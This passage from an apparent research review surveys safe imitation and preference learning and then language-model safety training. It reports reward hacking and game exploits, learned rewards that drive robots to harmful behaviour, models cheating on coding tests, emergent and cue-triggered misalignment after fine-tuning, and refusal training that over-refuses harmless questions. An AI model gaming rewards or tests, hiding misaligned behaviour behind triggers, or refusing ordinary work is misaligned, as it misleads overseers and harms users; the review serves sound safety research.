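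The votes come from demonstrations that the method assumes are safe, and in the robot tests the researchers had removed every demonstration that broke the rule. The confidence level therefore accounts for the risk of having too few demonstrations but not the risk of having unsafe ones. If the demonstrators speed, each new demonstration adds a vote for speeding, and the method relaxes the speed limit with growing confidence.

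SafeQIL, the 2026 method of Papadopoulos and Vouros, addresses another weakness of earlier methods. These often multiply the safety estimates of all the steps in a run, so a single doubtful step can make the whole run count as unsafe, and the learner gets no credit for returning to safety afterwards. SafeQIL values each step separately:

1. A network estimates how likely it is that a state belongs to the demonstrated ones.
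2. In states that look demonstrated, the learner earns the normal task reward. In other states it gets a penalty instead.
3. If a state looks unfamiliar, training pushes the value of any action there down to at most the value of the closest demonstrated step.

The learner can therefore return from unfamiliar states, and it is less likely to pursue high rewards there. Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that unfamiliar steps are worth no more than demonstrated ones if the program classifies every state as either safe or unsafe, but this is not guaranteed with the probabilities that the network actually outputs. The method does not correct for demonstrators who break rules, because it treats whatever they demonstrated as safe. If a driver rolls through the stop sign, rolling through it becomes a familiar state with a full reward.

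### Sorting the demonstrators or ranking their violations

Another approach assumes that the recordings come from different kinds of people. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2023 method by Qiao and colleagues for learning from such a mixture. At the stop sign, a program could separate the 70 drivers who rolled from the 30 who stopped and infer a constraint for each group. Every driver in the first group fits the rule "cross at no more than 5 km/h" and every driver in the second fits "stop", but the recordings don't show which rule is the law.

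An engineer who trusts the larger group gets the wrong answer here. Trusting the stricter group works at this sign, but the drivers who stop may be the ones who follow too closely on the motorway. Sorting drivers into groups also assumes that each driver is consistent, but the same driver may stop by day and roll through at night.

Papadimitriou and Brown bring in outside information and use the violations as evidence. A person sorts the demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The reward for the task is known, and the program looks for the penalties that best explain the grouping. If R_i and R_j are the average rewards per step of two demonstrations, penalties included, the model gives the probability that i belongs in a better group than j as

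e^(R_i − m) / (e^(R_i − m) + e^(R_j)),

leaving out a scale factor. The margin m controls how far apart two groups should be. With m = 0, a lead of 2 in reward gives a probability of 88%. With m = 2, the same probability requires a lead of 4, so the program has to find larger penalties to explain the grouping. Without margins, the model would treat hitting a pedestrian and brushing against a branch as two similar steps down a ranking.

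In one test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal past two forbidden regions with penalties of 10 and 100. From 60 demonstrations in each of three groups, the method identified both regions as forbidden, and adding margins brought the estimated penalties closer to the true ones. On the two running robots, it estimated the hidden limits to within about half a unit, using 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations. It took about an hour per robot, compared with about six hours for the method of Gaurav and colleagues, because it does not train a new policy for every candidate constraint.

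However, marking whole trips as unsafe, as in offline learning from marked trips, is not enough when violations differ in severity. The person ranking the trips must also judge how the gaps between groups compare, for instance that the step from bad to very bad is four times as large as the step from good to bad. The engineer must provide the task reward and either a list of features that might be forbidden or a formula for the constraint with only some numbers missing. In the experiments, software agents produced the demonstrations and the relative sizes of the gaps matched the true rewards, so the results do not show how well people would judge these gaps. A ranker who thinks rolling through stop signs is normal would put those trips in the good group, and the program would learn no penalty for it.

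## Can rankings take a learner beyond its demonstrators without making it less safe?

Papadimitriou and Brown start from a known reward and use sorted demonstrations to infer what is forbidden. Most ranking methods start without a stated reward, and the program infers from the ranking what makes one trip better than another. It can then search for a trip better than any in the recordings, which plain cloning cannot do. This appeals to an engineer who has only recordings of mediocre driving, but the result depends on what "better" meant to the person who ranked the trips.

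### Learning a reward from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX. A network assigns a reward r̂(s) to every state, and adding these up over a trajectory τ gives its predicted total, R̂(τ). The chance that a person prefers trajectory τ_j to trajectory τ_i then follows the same formula as in Papadimitriou and Brown's method, but with totals instead of averages and no margin:

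P = e^R̂(τ_j) / (e^R̂(τ_i) + e^R̂(τ_j)).

For each pair in which someone ranked τ_j higher, the loss is −log P. Once the network has learned to assign higher total rewards to higher-ranked trajectories, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy in a simulator to maximize the learned reward.

For predicted totals of 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the ranker prefers the first trajectory. If the ranker does, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the ranker prefers the other, the pair adds 1.31, and training pushes the totals towards the opposite order. Engineers also use this formula to train chat models.

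Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, too few to train a large network. T-REX therefore cuts thousands of short snippets from the demonstrations and treats a snippet from a better trajectory as the better snippet. This assumption is often false for a single pair, but the errors partly cancel over many pairs. It also means that a snippet of a highly ranked driver running a red light usually counts as a good example.

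### Making a ranking out of noise

T-REX needs somebody to rank the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed this requirement with a method called D-REX:

1. Clone the demonstrations.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε at each step and its own action otherwise.
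3. Rank the runs by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX and optimise it.

The method assumes that the demonstrators did better than random behaviour and that more noise makes the clone worse. In tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, the clone's true score did fall almost steadily as the noise increased.

The table gives both methods' scores on Atari games. Partly trained software agents supplied the demonstrations, which differed between the two studies. Both studies hid the score display from the reward network, but the demonstrations for T-REX were ranked by their true scores, so the ranking had no errors.

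| Game | T-REX, best demonstration | T-REX, learner | D-REX, best demonstration | D-REX, learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

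T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and D-REX in six of seven. Each learner's score comes from the best of three training runs, and an engineer without the true reward could not tell which run that was. Results on simulated robots were more mixed. With weak demonstrations, T-REX made a two-legged running robot travel 46.9 units, while the best demonstration had reached 12.5. With better demonstrations, a four-legged robot travelled only 7.3 units, while the best demonstration had reached 54.6.

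A learner can go beyond its demonstrators by finding tricks, as happened in Q*bert. The T-REX learner found that it could score repeatedly by luring an enemy over the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. The D-REX learner exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Such tricks are harmless in a game, but a learner searching the same way on a road could find manoeuvres that no driver in the archive had tried.

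People make mistakes when they rank demonstrations. When Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare the T-REX demonstrations, the majority answer was right for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. The workers were least accurate on Enduro, a racing game, where T-REX scored almost nothing.

### When improvement is guaranteed

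Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learner must beat its demonstrators. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose absolute sizes add up to at most 1. Let e be the largest error of this reward in any state. Let g be the largest difference, over all features, between the discounted total that the learner collects and the total that the best possible policy would collect. If J* is the best possible return and J_D the demonstrators' average return, both measured by the true reward, the learner is certain to do better than J_D if

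J* − J_D > g + 2e/(1 − γ).

With a discount γ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If e is 0.1 and g is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 + (2 × 0.1)/0.1 = 2.5, so improvement is guaranteed only if the demonstrators average more than 2.5 below the best return. If the best return is 9, the guarantee covers demonstrators who average 6 but not those who average 7. The factor of 2 appears because the learned reward may be too low wherever the best policy goes and too high wherever the learner goes.

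The condition is harder to meet when the demonstrators are better, because they leave less room for improvement. With an error of 0.5 it is impossible to meet, because the right-hand side is at least 10. An engineer cannot check the condition without knowing the true reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learners may still improve on their demonstrators when it fails.

The theorem's main limitation for safety is that it covers reward but not rule violations. A learner could satisfy it and still break twice as many rules as the demonstrators. Even if the true reward includes a penalty for each violation, the theorem covers only the total, so a large gain in speed can outweigh extra violations.

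Rankings narrow down the rewards that could explain the data. A ranking of alternative routes shows whether they are slightly slower or end at a broken bridge, which recordings of the best route alone do not show. For rewards built from a fixed set of features, Brown and colleagues estimate that each random comparison halves the set of candidates, so ten comparisons remove 99.9% of them. The remaining rewards fit the ranker's judgments, even where the ranker overlooked something.

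### Ranking trips by speed of arrival

None of the T-REX or D-REX experiments measured a safety cost, so predicting what the methods would do with unsafe driving depends partly on reasoning.

Suppose three drivers cover the same ten kilometres in 15, 12 and 10 minutes, at average speeds of 40, 50 and 60 km/h, on a road with a limit of 50. Somebody ranks the trips by time of arrival. A reward that rises with speed fits this ranking perfectly. A clone of the three drivers would stay near the speeds they drove, but a program that maximises the learned reward would earn more by exceeding 60. If the faster drivers also rolled through more stop signs, a reward for doing so fits the ranking just as well, and the learned reward may partly favour that too.

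Similar reasoning applies to D-REX, although it has no human ranker. Suppose a clone drives at 70 km/h in the same 50 zone without noise, and averages 20 km/h at full noise, when it uses the pedals at random. If average speed falls in proportion to the noise, it is 45 km/h at half noise. D-REX ranks the least noisy run highest, so it may learn to reward speed. Noise would also make the car leave its lane and hit things more often, which D-REX should learn to avoid. By this reasoning, D-REX would remove unsafe acts that come from clumsiness and strengthen those that come from habit.

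The published experiments offer some indirect evidence. In Enduro, the D-REX reward was lowest when the car was falling behind another racer, and covering the speedometer in that image noticeably changed the network's output. This fits the argument but does not test it, because speed is the goal of a racing game. The D-REX learner's lowest score was also higher than the demonstrator's lowest in six of seven games, which Brown and colleagues describe as safer behaviour. But the lowest game score is a poor measure of safety, because a fast driver who breaks rules could still score well.

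D-REX's treatment of inaction is more worrying for risky tasks. Its learners sometimes sat at the start screen collecting small rewards for staying alive, so the researchers added runs in which the player does nothing and ranked them below all others. They acknowledge that doing nothing may be the best choice in a very risky situation. For example, a driver should wait at a junction where the view is blocked.

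### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test of the argument about noise in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward networks for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching a person's itch. As in D-REX, they generated the training runs by adding varying amounts of noise to a policy. But the policy was a trained expert instead of a clone, and they used the true reward to decide which run in each pair was better. Each network learned from 52,326 comparisons.

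| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. In the training runs, high-reward states had slightly faster rotation, so the network learned a small reward for speed. The optimiser then spun the arm far faster than in any training run, until the total reward for speed outweighed everything else. Noisy runs can therefore teach a reward for speed, as the argument about D-REX predicts. The match isn't exact, because the preferences here came from the true reward rather than from D-REX's rule of ranking runs by noise.

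In the feeding task, nearly every training run brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. So the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, which earned more than twice as much learned reward as feeding the person properly.

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so better optimisation would not have helped. High accuracy on new comparisons did not reveal this problem, because those comparisons came from the same kind of runs as the training data. Tien and colleagues found that some rewards with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. Adding a penalty for leaving the training data made the results worse, because the optimiser exploited the penalty as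 well.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speed, helped a lot in the reaching task. It did not solve the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the robot needs. Missing inputs also caused failures. When the reward network could not observe the food, the robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A reward network for driving that cannot detect cyclists would presumably fail in a similar way, even if many people ranked the trips with cyclists in mind.

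### Keeping many possible rewards

A single learned reward doesn't indicate how uncertain it is. Bayesian REX, introduced in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020), keeps a large sample of rewards consistent with the ranking. A network first learns to summarise each game screen in 64 numbers, and every candidate reward is a different weighted sum of these. The program draws candidates at random, and those that explain the ranking better appear more often. Testing a candidate takes a few multiplications instead of a new round of training, so a laptop can draw 100,000 in about five minutes.

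To assess a policy, the program totals each of the 64 numbers over each run, averages the totals across runs, and uses these averages to calculate the policy's return under every sampled reward. With 200,000 samples, the 95% lower bound is the value that the lowest 10,000 returns fall below. A policy with a high average return but a very low bound scores well under most of the sampled rewards that could explain the ranking and very badly under a few.

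The bound exposed one cheat immediately. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived until the game timed out. Its average predicted return was 102.5, against 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies, but its lower bound was −1,557. Breakout was harder:

| Breakout policy | True score | Lower bound, 12 ranked games | Lower bound, 14 ranked games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest partly trained | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
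| Best partly trained | 41 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| Trained on the likeliest reward | 401 | −370.2 | 289.1 |

With 12 ranked games, the bound made the best policy look by far the riskiest, and the idle policy look safer than one that played badly. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so no ranked game showed what happens when a player breaks the upper rows of bricks, and the ranking left open the possibility that this was bad. Brown and colleagues then added one game by the best policy, ranked first, and one by the idle policy, ranked last, which corrected both bounds. It helped that somebody could watch the new policies play, which is harder to arrange when a bad policy might crash a car.

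They also tested the bounds on human players' games of Enduro. A player who rammed other cars got the lowest bound, −214, while one who stayed beside the last car got −161. Both had a true score of zero, so the sampled rewards reflected something about dangerous driving. In Enduro, however, a collision slows the car and makes it lose places. On real roads, speeding or rolling through an empty junction usually saves time, so a ranking by performance would place the unsafe driver higher.

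The 95% figure depends on the model of how people rank, the 64 learned numbers and the initial assumptions about rewards. If none of the numbers distinguishes a full stop from a rolling one, every sampled reward gives both the same value, and the bound does not reflect the difference. Like the D-REX theorem, the bound applies to expected reward and does not limit cost.

### Rankings from people with different goals

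If the people who rank trips care about safety as well as speed, their rankings contain information about both. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) ask when a program can recover a shared safety rule from the rankings of people who otherwise want different things. They model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty of K for every unsafe step.

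They prove that if K is more than 2L times the largest personal reward for a single step, where L is the number of steps in a trajectory, everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. With unlimited comparisons, a single reward learned from the whole crowd then also ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. For trips of 100 steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, K must exceed 200, because two trips can differ by up to 200 in personal reward and one unsafe step must outweigh that difference. Someone who would roll through a stop sign to save three seconds does not value safety this highly, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

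A second theorem describes what happens when one group supplies most of the comparisons. Suppose there are M possible trajectories. For every pair on which people disagree, the group's own ranking places at least N others between the two. If the group's share of the data exceeds

(M − 1)/(M + N),

the learned reward puts all trajectories in exactly that group's order. With M = 10 and N = 4, the threshold is 64%. The formula applies whatever the group wants. If more than 64% of the comparisons come from people who would rather arrive early than stop at signs, the learned reward ranks the trips their way and the careful minority has no effect on the order.

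Lin and Brown tested both effects on simulated running tasks where one group supplied ten times as much data as the others and all groups shared the safety rule. The learned reward was higher for safe runs than for unsafe ones, but it was also too high for runs that suited the majority's goal. Adding such a reward to a new task's reward can pull the learner towards the wrong goal, and the result depends heavily on how the two are weighted.

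They therefore combine policies instead of rewards. Their program learns a set of skills from the crowd's preferences, each matching what some of the people wanted, and then trains a higher-level policy to choose among the skills to earn the new task's reward. Every skill should already respect the shared rule. In their tests, optimising the new reward directly led to severe violations. Combining skills greatly reduced the safety cost and performed about as well as methods that knew the true cost. It also coped much better with unequal amounts of data. However, the argument does not guarantee that switching between two safe skills is safe, for instance from overtaking to braking while another car is close behind.

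### Judging safety separately

A single ranking makes the learned reward trade safety against speed. If somebody ranks a trip that saves five minutes but runs a red light above a slower, lawful trip, the reward has to treat running the light as less bad than losing five minutes. Asking separately which trip went better and which was safer avoids weighing one against the other. The program can then maximise reward under a separate limit on unsafe behaviour.

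Even a ranking by safety gives only the order of the costs, not their size. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) shows why this matters for a limit on average cost. Suppose nine runs cost 10 each and a tenth, in which one collision leads to several more, costs 200. The average is 29, well above a limit of 20. A cost network could learn −1 for each of the nine and 5 for the tenth, with zero as the limit. It would rank the runs correctly and correctly label each one as safe or unsafe, but its average would be −0.4, so the learner would be wrongly judged to be within the limit.

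Li and colleagues' method, PbCRL, learns from comparisons of which run was safer and from labels marking each run as safe or unsafe. For an unsafe run with predicted cost C, the standard loss is −log σ(C), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). PbCRL instead uses −log σ(C − δ), which pushes C upwards more strongly, even after it has passed zero. At C = 1, a δ of 1 makes the push almost twice as strong. Li and colleagues prove that this gives more weight to very high costs, but not that the predicted costs match the true ones. During training, PbCRL collects labels on some of the learner's own runs and adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share.

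The learner practises in a simulator with a known task reward. In the table, each pair of numbers is the average reward followed by the average true cost.

| Navigation task | Cost limit | True costs known | Standard loss | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 23.4 / 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 3.2 / 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 9.0 / 50.8 | 8.7 / 37.5 |

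With the standard loss, average costs exceeded the limit on all three navigation tasks and two of the three running tasks. PbCRL kept average costs within the limit on all six, as well as on two simulated motorway tasks. An earlier method that learns to classify steps as safe or unsafe also stayed within the limits but received far less reward, including a negative reward on the button task.

PbCRL needs the labels on the learner's own runs. Without them, its cost rose to 22.7 on the goal task and 37.5 on the pushing task, both above the limit. The choice of δ also matters, since a value of 2 made the learner too cautious. Li and colleagues assume that people's answers are error-free, but the online workers who ranked Atari gameplay for T-REX got 12% to 41% of pairs wrong.

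An archive allows no practice runs at all. For this case, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, developed PreSA, which works from recorded segments alone. People say which of two segments did the task better and mark each one as safe or unsafe. PreSA trains a policy directly from these answers, without first learning a reward or a cost. It scores a segment by how much more likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions than a clone of all the data:

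score = β Σ log(π(a | s)/π_clone(a | s)),

where β sets the scale. At the stop sign where the clone rolls through with probability 0.7, a policy that rolls with probability 0.1 gives rolling a score of −1.95 and stopping a score of 1.10, if β is 1. Training raises the score of the segment that did the task better, subject to a constraint that safe segments should score above the average and unsafe ones below it. A self-adjusting weight enforces the constraint.

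Gong and colleagues tested PreSA on the DSRL benchmark with 10,000 pairs of segments. They generated the answers from the true rewards and costs, so the answers contained no errors. The table covers the 17 tasks for which they give individual results. The first two methods used the true costs, while the other two used only the answers.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Reward, SafetyGymnasium | Reward, BulletSafetyGym | Reward, MetaDrive |
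|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning safe trajectories | 13 of 17 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 7 of 17 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| The same with learned reward and cost | 5 of 17 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| PreSA | 14 of 17 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

PreSA was about as safe as deleting data with full knowledge of the costs, and it earned more reward in driving but less on the robot tasks. It did not go beyond its demonstrators in any useful sense, since cloning all of the data, though unsafe, earned more reward than it did in every group of tasks.

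The theorem behind PreSA supports a weaker claim than the one Gong and colleagues draw from it. They prove that a policy's safety score on the recorded segments is close to its score on new segments from the same source, and they conclude that a policy that passes will very probably remain safe in use. But the theorem does not cover the segments that the new policy itself produces. The reward networks of Tien and colleagues were accurate on segments from the original source but failed on those a new policy produced.

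They also ran one of the few tests with real human answers, on two simulated driving tasks (an intersection and a U-turn). People compared and labelled recorded driving, and later judged the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each run.

| Method | Runs judged safe | Task performance relative to PreSA |
|---|---|---|
| PreSA, separate answers on task and safety | 85% | 1.00 |
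| One overall ranking | 77% | 0.91 |
| Learned reward and cost, then a Constrained Decision Transformer | 63% | 0.87 |

Separate answers did better than one overall ranking on both measures, but the evidence is weak. Each method had three trained policies, and each policy drove ten runs. If that was done for both tasks, each method had 60 runs, and the gap between 85% and 77% is about five runs, which could easily be chance. The judges still considered about one in seven PreSA runs unsafe.

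## Do these methods work for language models trained on human text?

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and its next state is that text with the token added. In pretraining, developers train the network on web pages, books and code with the same logarithmic loss as in behaviour cloning. Supervised fine-tuning continues training with this loss on a much smaller set of requests paired with written answers.

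*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining as imitation of internet text, including its falsehoods, insults and buggy code. A model that closely matches the posts on a programming forum will write insecure code about as often as the forum's users do.

A program can measure unsafe driving, for example by detecting contact with another car. There is no agreed way to compute the harm in a text, because it depends on who asked for the text and what they do next, which the text seldom reveals. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, point out that the facts behind a vaccine can also help somebody make a biological weapon. Developers therefore rely on word lists and trained classifiers. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of such filters, found that they most often target hateful or toxic language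 and explicit sexual content, categories that do not include insecure code or bad medical advice.

### Filtering the training text

For language models, the equivalent of deleting unsafe driving is removing unsafe text before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with text about biology that could help somebody build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 550 billion tokens. Their simplest filter removed every document containing two or more blocklisted terms, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A second version passed the flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier and removed only 5% of that stage's documents. To keep the amount of science in the data roughly constant, the team replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had approved. Filtering used less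 than 1% of the computation for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to recognise a correct answer without seeing the alternatives side by side. The team observed no loss of unrelated skills. Further training on 300 million tokens of the missing biology restored little of the models' knowledge of it. However, the models could still use a dangerous passage if somebody pasted it into the prompt.

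Deletion reduced performance much more in the driving benchmark, where the same trips contained both the skill and the violations. It removed over half the reward. Weapons-related biology appears in a small share of documents, and those documents contribute little to a model's other abilities, so the comparison makes filtering look better than it is.

Filtering smaller pieces of text helps when wanted and unwanted content are closer together. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while trying to keep biology. They compared removing whole documents with filtering single tokens. To filter medical tokens, they either let the model read them as context without training it to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering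 damaged biology ability less than document filtering did.

The largest models tested had 1.8 billion parameters. The model filtered with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model would if trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exams but did not do noticeably worse on other multiple-choice tests.

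A driving network with a gap in its training data may still cross the solid line at the parked lorry. A language model with a similar gap also has to produce some answer, but it is unlikely to guess an obscure fact correctly. This may be why filtering works better for removing knowledge than for removing habits. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works better for knowledge, because models trained on text without toxic or harmful content have sometimes resisted manipulation less well than unfiltered ones.

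An experiment with one-billion-parameter models supports these methods. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that more toxic text in pretraining made the raw model more toxic but gave toxicity a more distinct internal representation, so later interventions could remove it with less damage to other abilities. Developers still filter their training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data, followed by separate safety training. It leaves detectors for individual harms to future models.

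### Marking text instead of deleting it

Korbak and colleagues kept the bad text and labelled it. A scoring model rates each sentence or line, and the program puts a "good" mark before those above a threshold and a "bad" mark before the rest. The language model then learns what usually follows each mark. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes using the trained model by starting the text with the "good" mark and preventing the model from producing the "bad" one. The Constrained Decision Transformer works in much the same way when an engineer asks it for a low cost.

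Marking gave the best balance between following preferences and keeping skill among the five training objectives that Korbak and colleagues compared. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by corrective fine-tuning. The models were small, with about 100 million parameters according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a later variant that scatters a warning mark through unsafe passages, at 5% of their length. When the model writes, a search procedure avoids continuations that are likely to lead to the mark.

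Lee and colleagues use a mark to teach a model to refuse hazardous questions. They continue pretraining the model on biology papers with the mark before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune it on 2,000 hazardous questions in two versions, one with the mark and the dangerous answer, the other with no mark and a refusal. Users of the finished model never get the mark. The table gives the share of multiple-choice questions that a 14-billion-parameter model answered correctly. Guessing would give about 25%, and a refusal counts as wrong.

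| Training | Hazardous biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusals only | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Unlearning (scrambling the knowledge) | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Marked answers and refusals | 17.9% | 74.2% |

A model that had learned only to refuse also refused many harmless questions. Learning the dangerous answers as well made refusal more selective. To test this, Lee and colleagues varied how many of the marked answers were correct, and models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively. Even so, when the marked model had to write out its answers, it refused 30% of ordinary virology questions, compared with 48% for the model trained only on refusals. Side effects also varied by model, and the smallest model's score on other subjects fell from 63.9% to 49.8%.

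The knowledge is still in the network, so the method suits only companies that keep their models' weights private. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that would still lack the knowledge after someone downloaded and retrained it.

### Separate scores for help and harm

Dai and colleagues applied the constrained Markov decision process to chatbots in 2023 with Safe RLHF. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a model learns from people's comparisons of answers. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes Safe RLHF, one network learns a reward from judgements of helpfulness and another learns a cost from judgements of harm. Training then maximises average reward under a limit on average cost, using a self-adjusting penalty like those in primal-dual methods. Another term keeps the model close to its starting point.

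The limit applies only to the average of a learned harm score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training, while the paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model generates text. The high-confidence test of Chittepu and colleagues, also in this family, adds a statistical guarantee for the same kind of score. The results for filtering, marking and the fine-tuning remedies that follow are only empirical measurements.

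### When a narrow bad example spreads

A driving model trained on demonstrations of rolling through stop signs mostly learns just that habit, but language models can generalise much further from unsafe examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it. In the original tests, fine-tuning on the same insecure code did not cause it either when the user had asked for the code for a class.

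Even harmless examples can produce the effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the training data make the model treat its role as malicious, which affects everything it writes.

The cause of emergent misalignment is still in dispute. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how it would do on them afterwards. This suggests that part of the pattern is present before the fine-tuning. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved.

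*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Models usually learned the task before becoming misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), however, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, since the second paper also notes that misalignment rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

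### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Training on the code was harmless when the prompts requested it, which suggested a remedy called inoculation prompting. Two teams published it independently in October 2025. The engineer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves the request out when people use the model.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a certain dangerous answer. The loss on that answer is log(1/0.01) = 4.6, and training changes the network a lot to reduce it. If a prompt asking for dangerous advice raises the chance to 90%, the loss is only 0.1, so the model learns little about giving dangerous advice. It still learns the answer's other features, such as its language or technical skill, because the prompt didn't make those more likely. Tan and colleagues propose this explanation, and one of their experiments fits it. They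 trained a model on answers in capitalised Spanish, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English, often in capitals.

They also used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" when training models on examples of insecure code, cheating on tests and unpopular tastes. The prompt greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three cases, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on. For example, the model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. An engineer who wants the model to write secure code has to use a training prompt that specifically asks for insecure code.

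Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, did target the narrow behaviour. They trained a model on programs that cheat by returning the expected answer to a visible test instead of solving the problem. With two of four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, even though every example was a cheat, presumably because it had learned syntax and how to follow instructions. Of the results here, this is the closest to learning to drive from people who speed without learning to speed, since the same demonstrations contain both the skill and the violation.

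Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The method can be sensitive to wording. In a test on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the prompt much less effective. The engineer must also know the unwanted behaviour in advance.

Companies already use inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75 to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment from cheating in production training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small reinforcement-learning test, two models cheated almost every time with the training prompt and almost never without it.

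### Behaviour that comes back with a cue

A model may still have the behaviour even if it rarely shows it without the prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment by adding cues that resembled the training data.

The first remedy is to mix in good examples. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

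The second remedy, further training on good examples, did better. After 10,000 examples, only 0.41% of answers to prompts with the coding cue were misaligned, though this was still ten times the rate without the cue.

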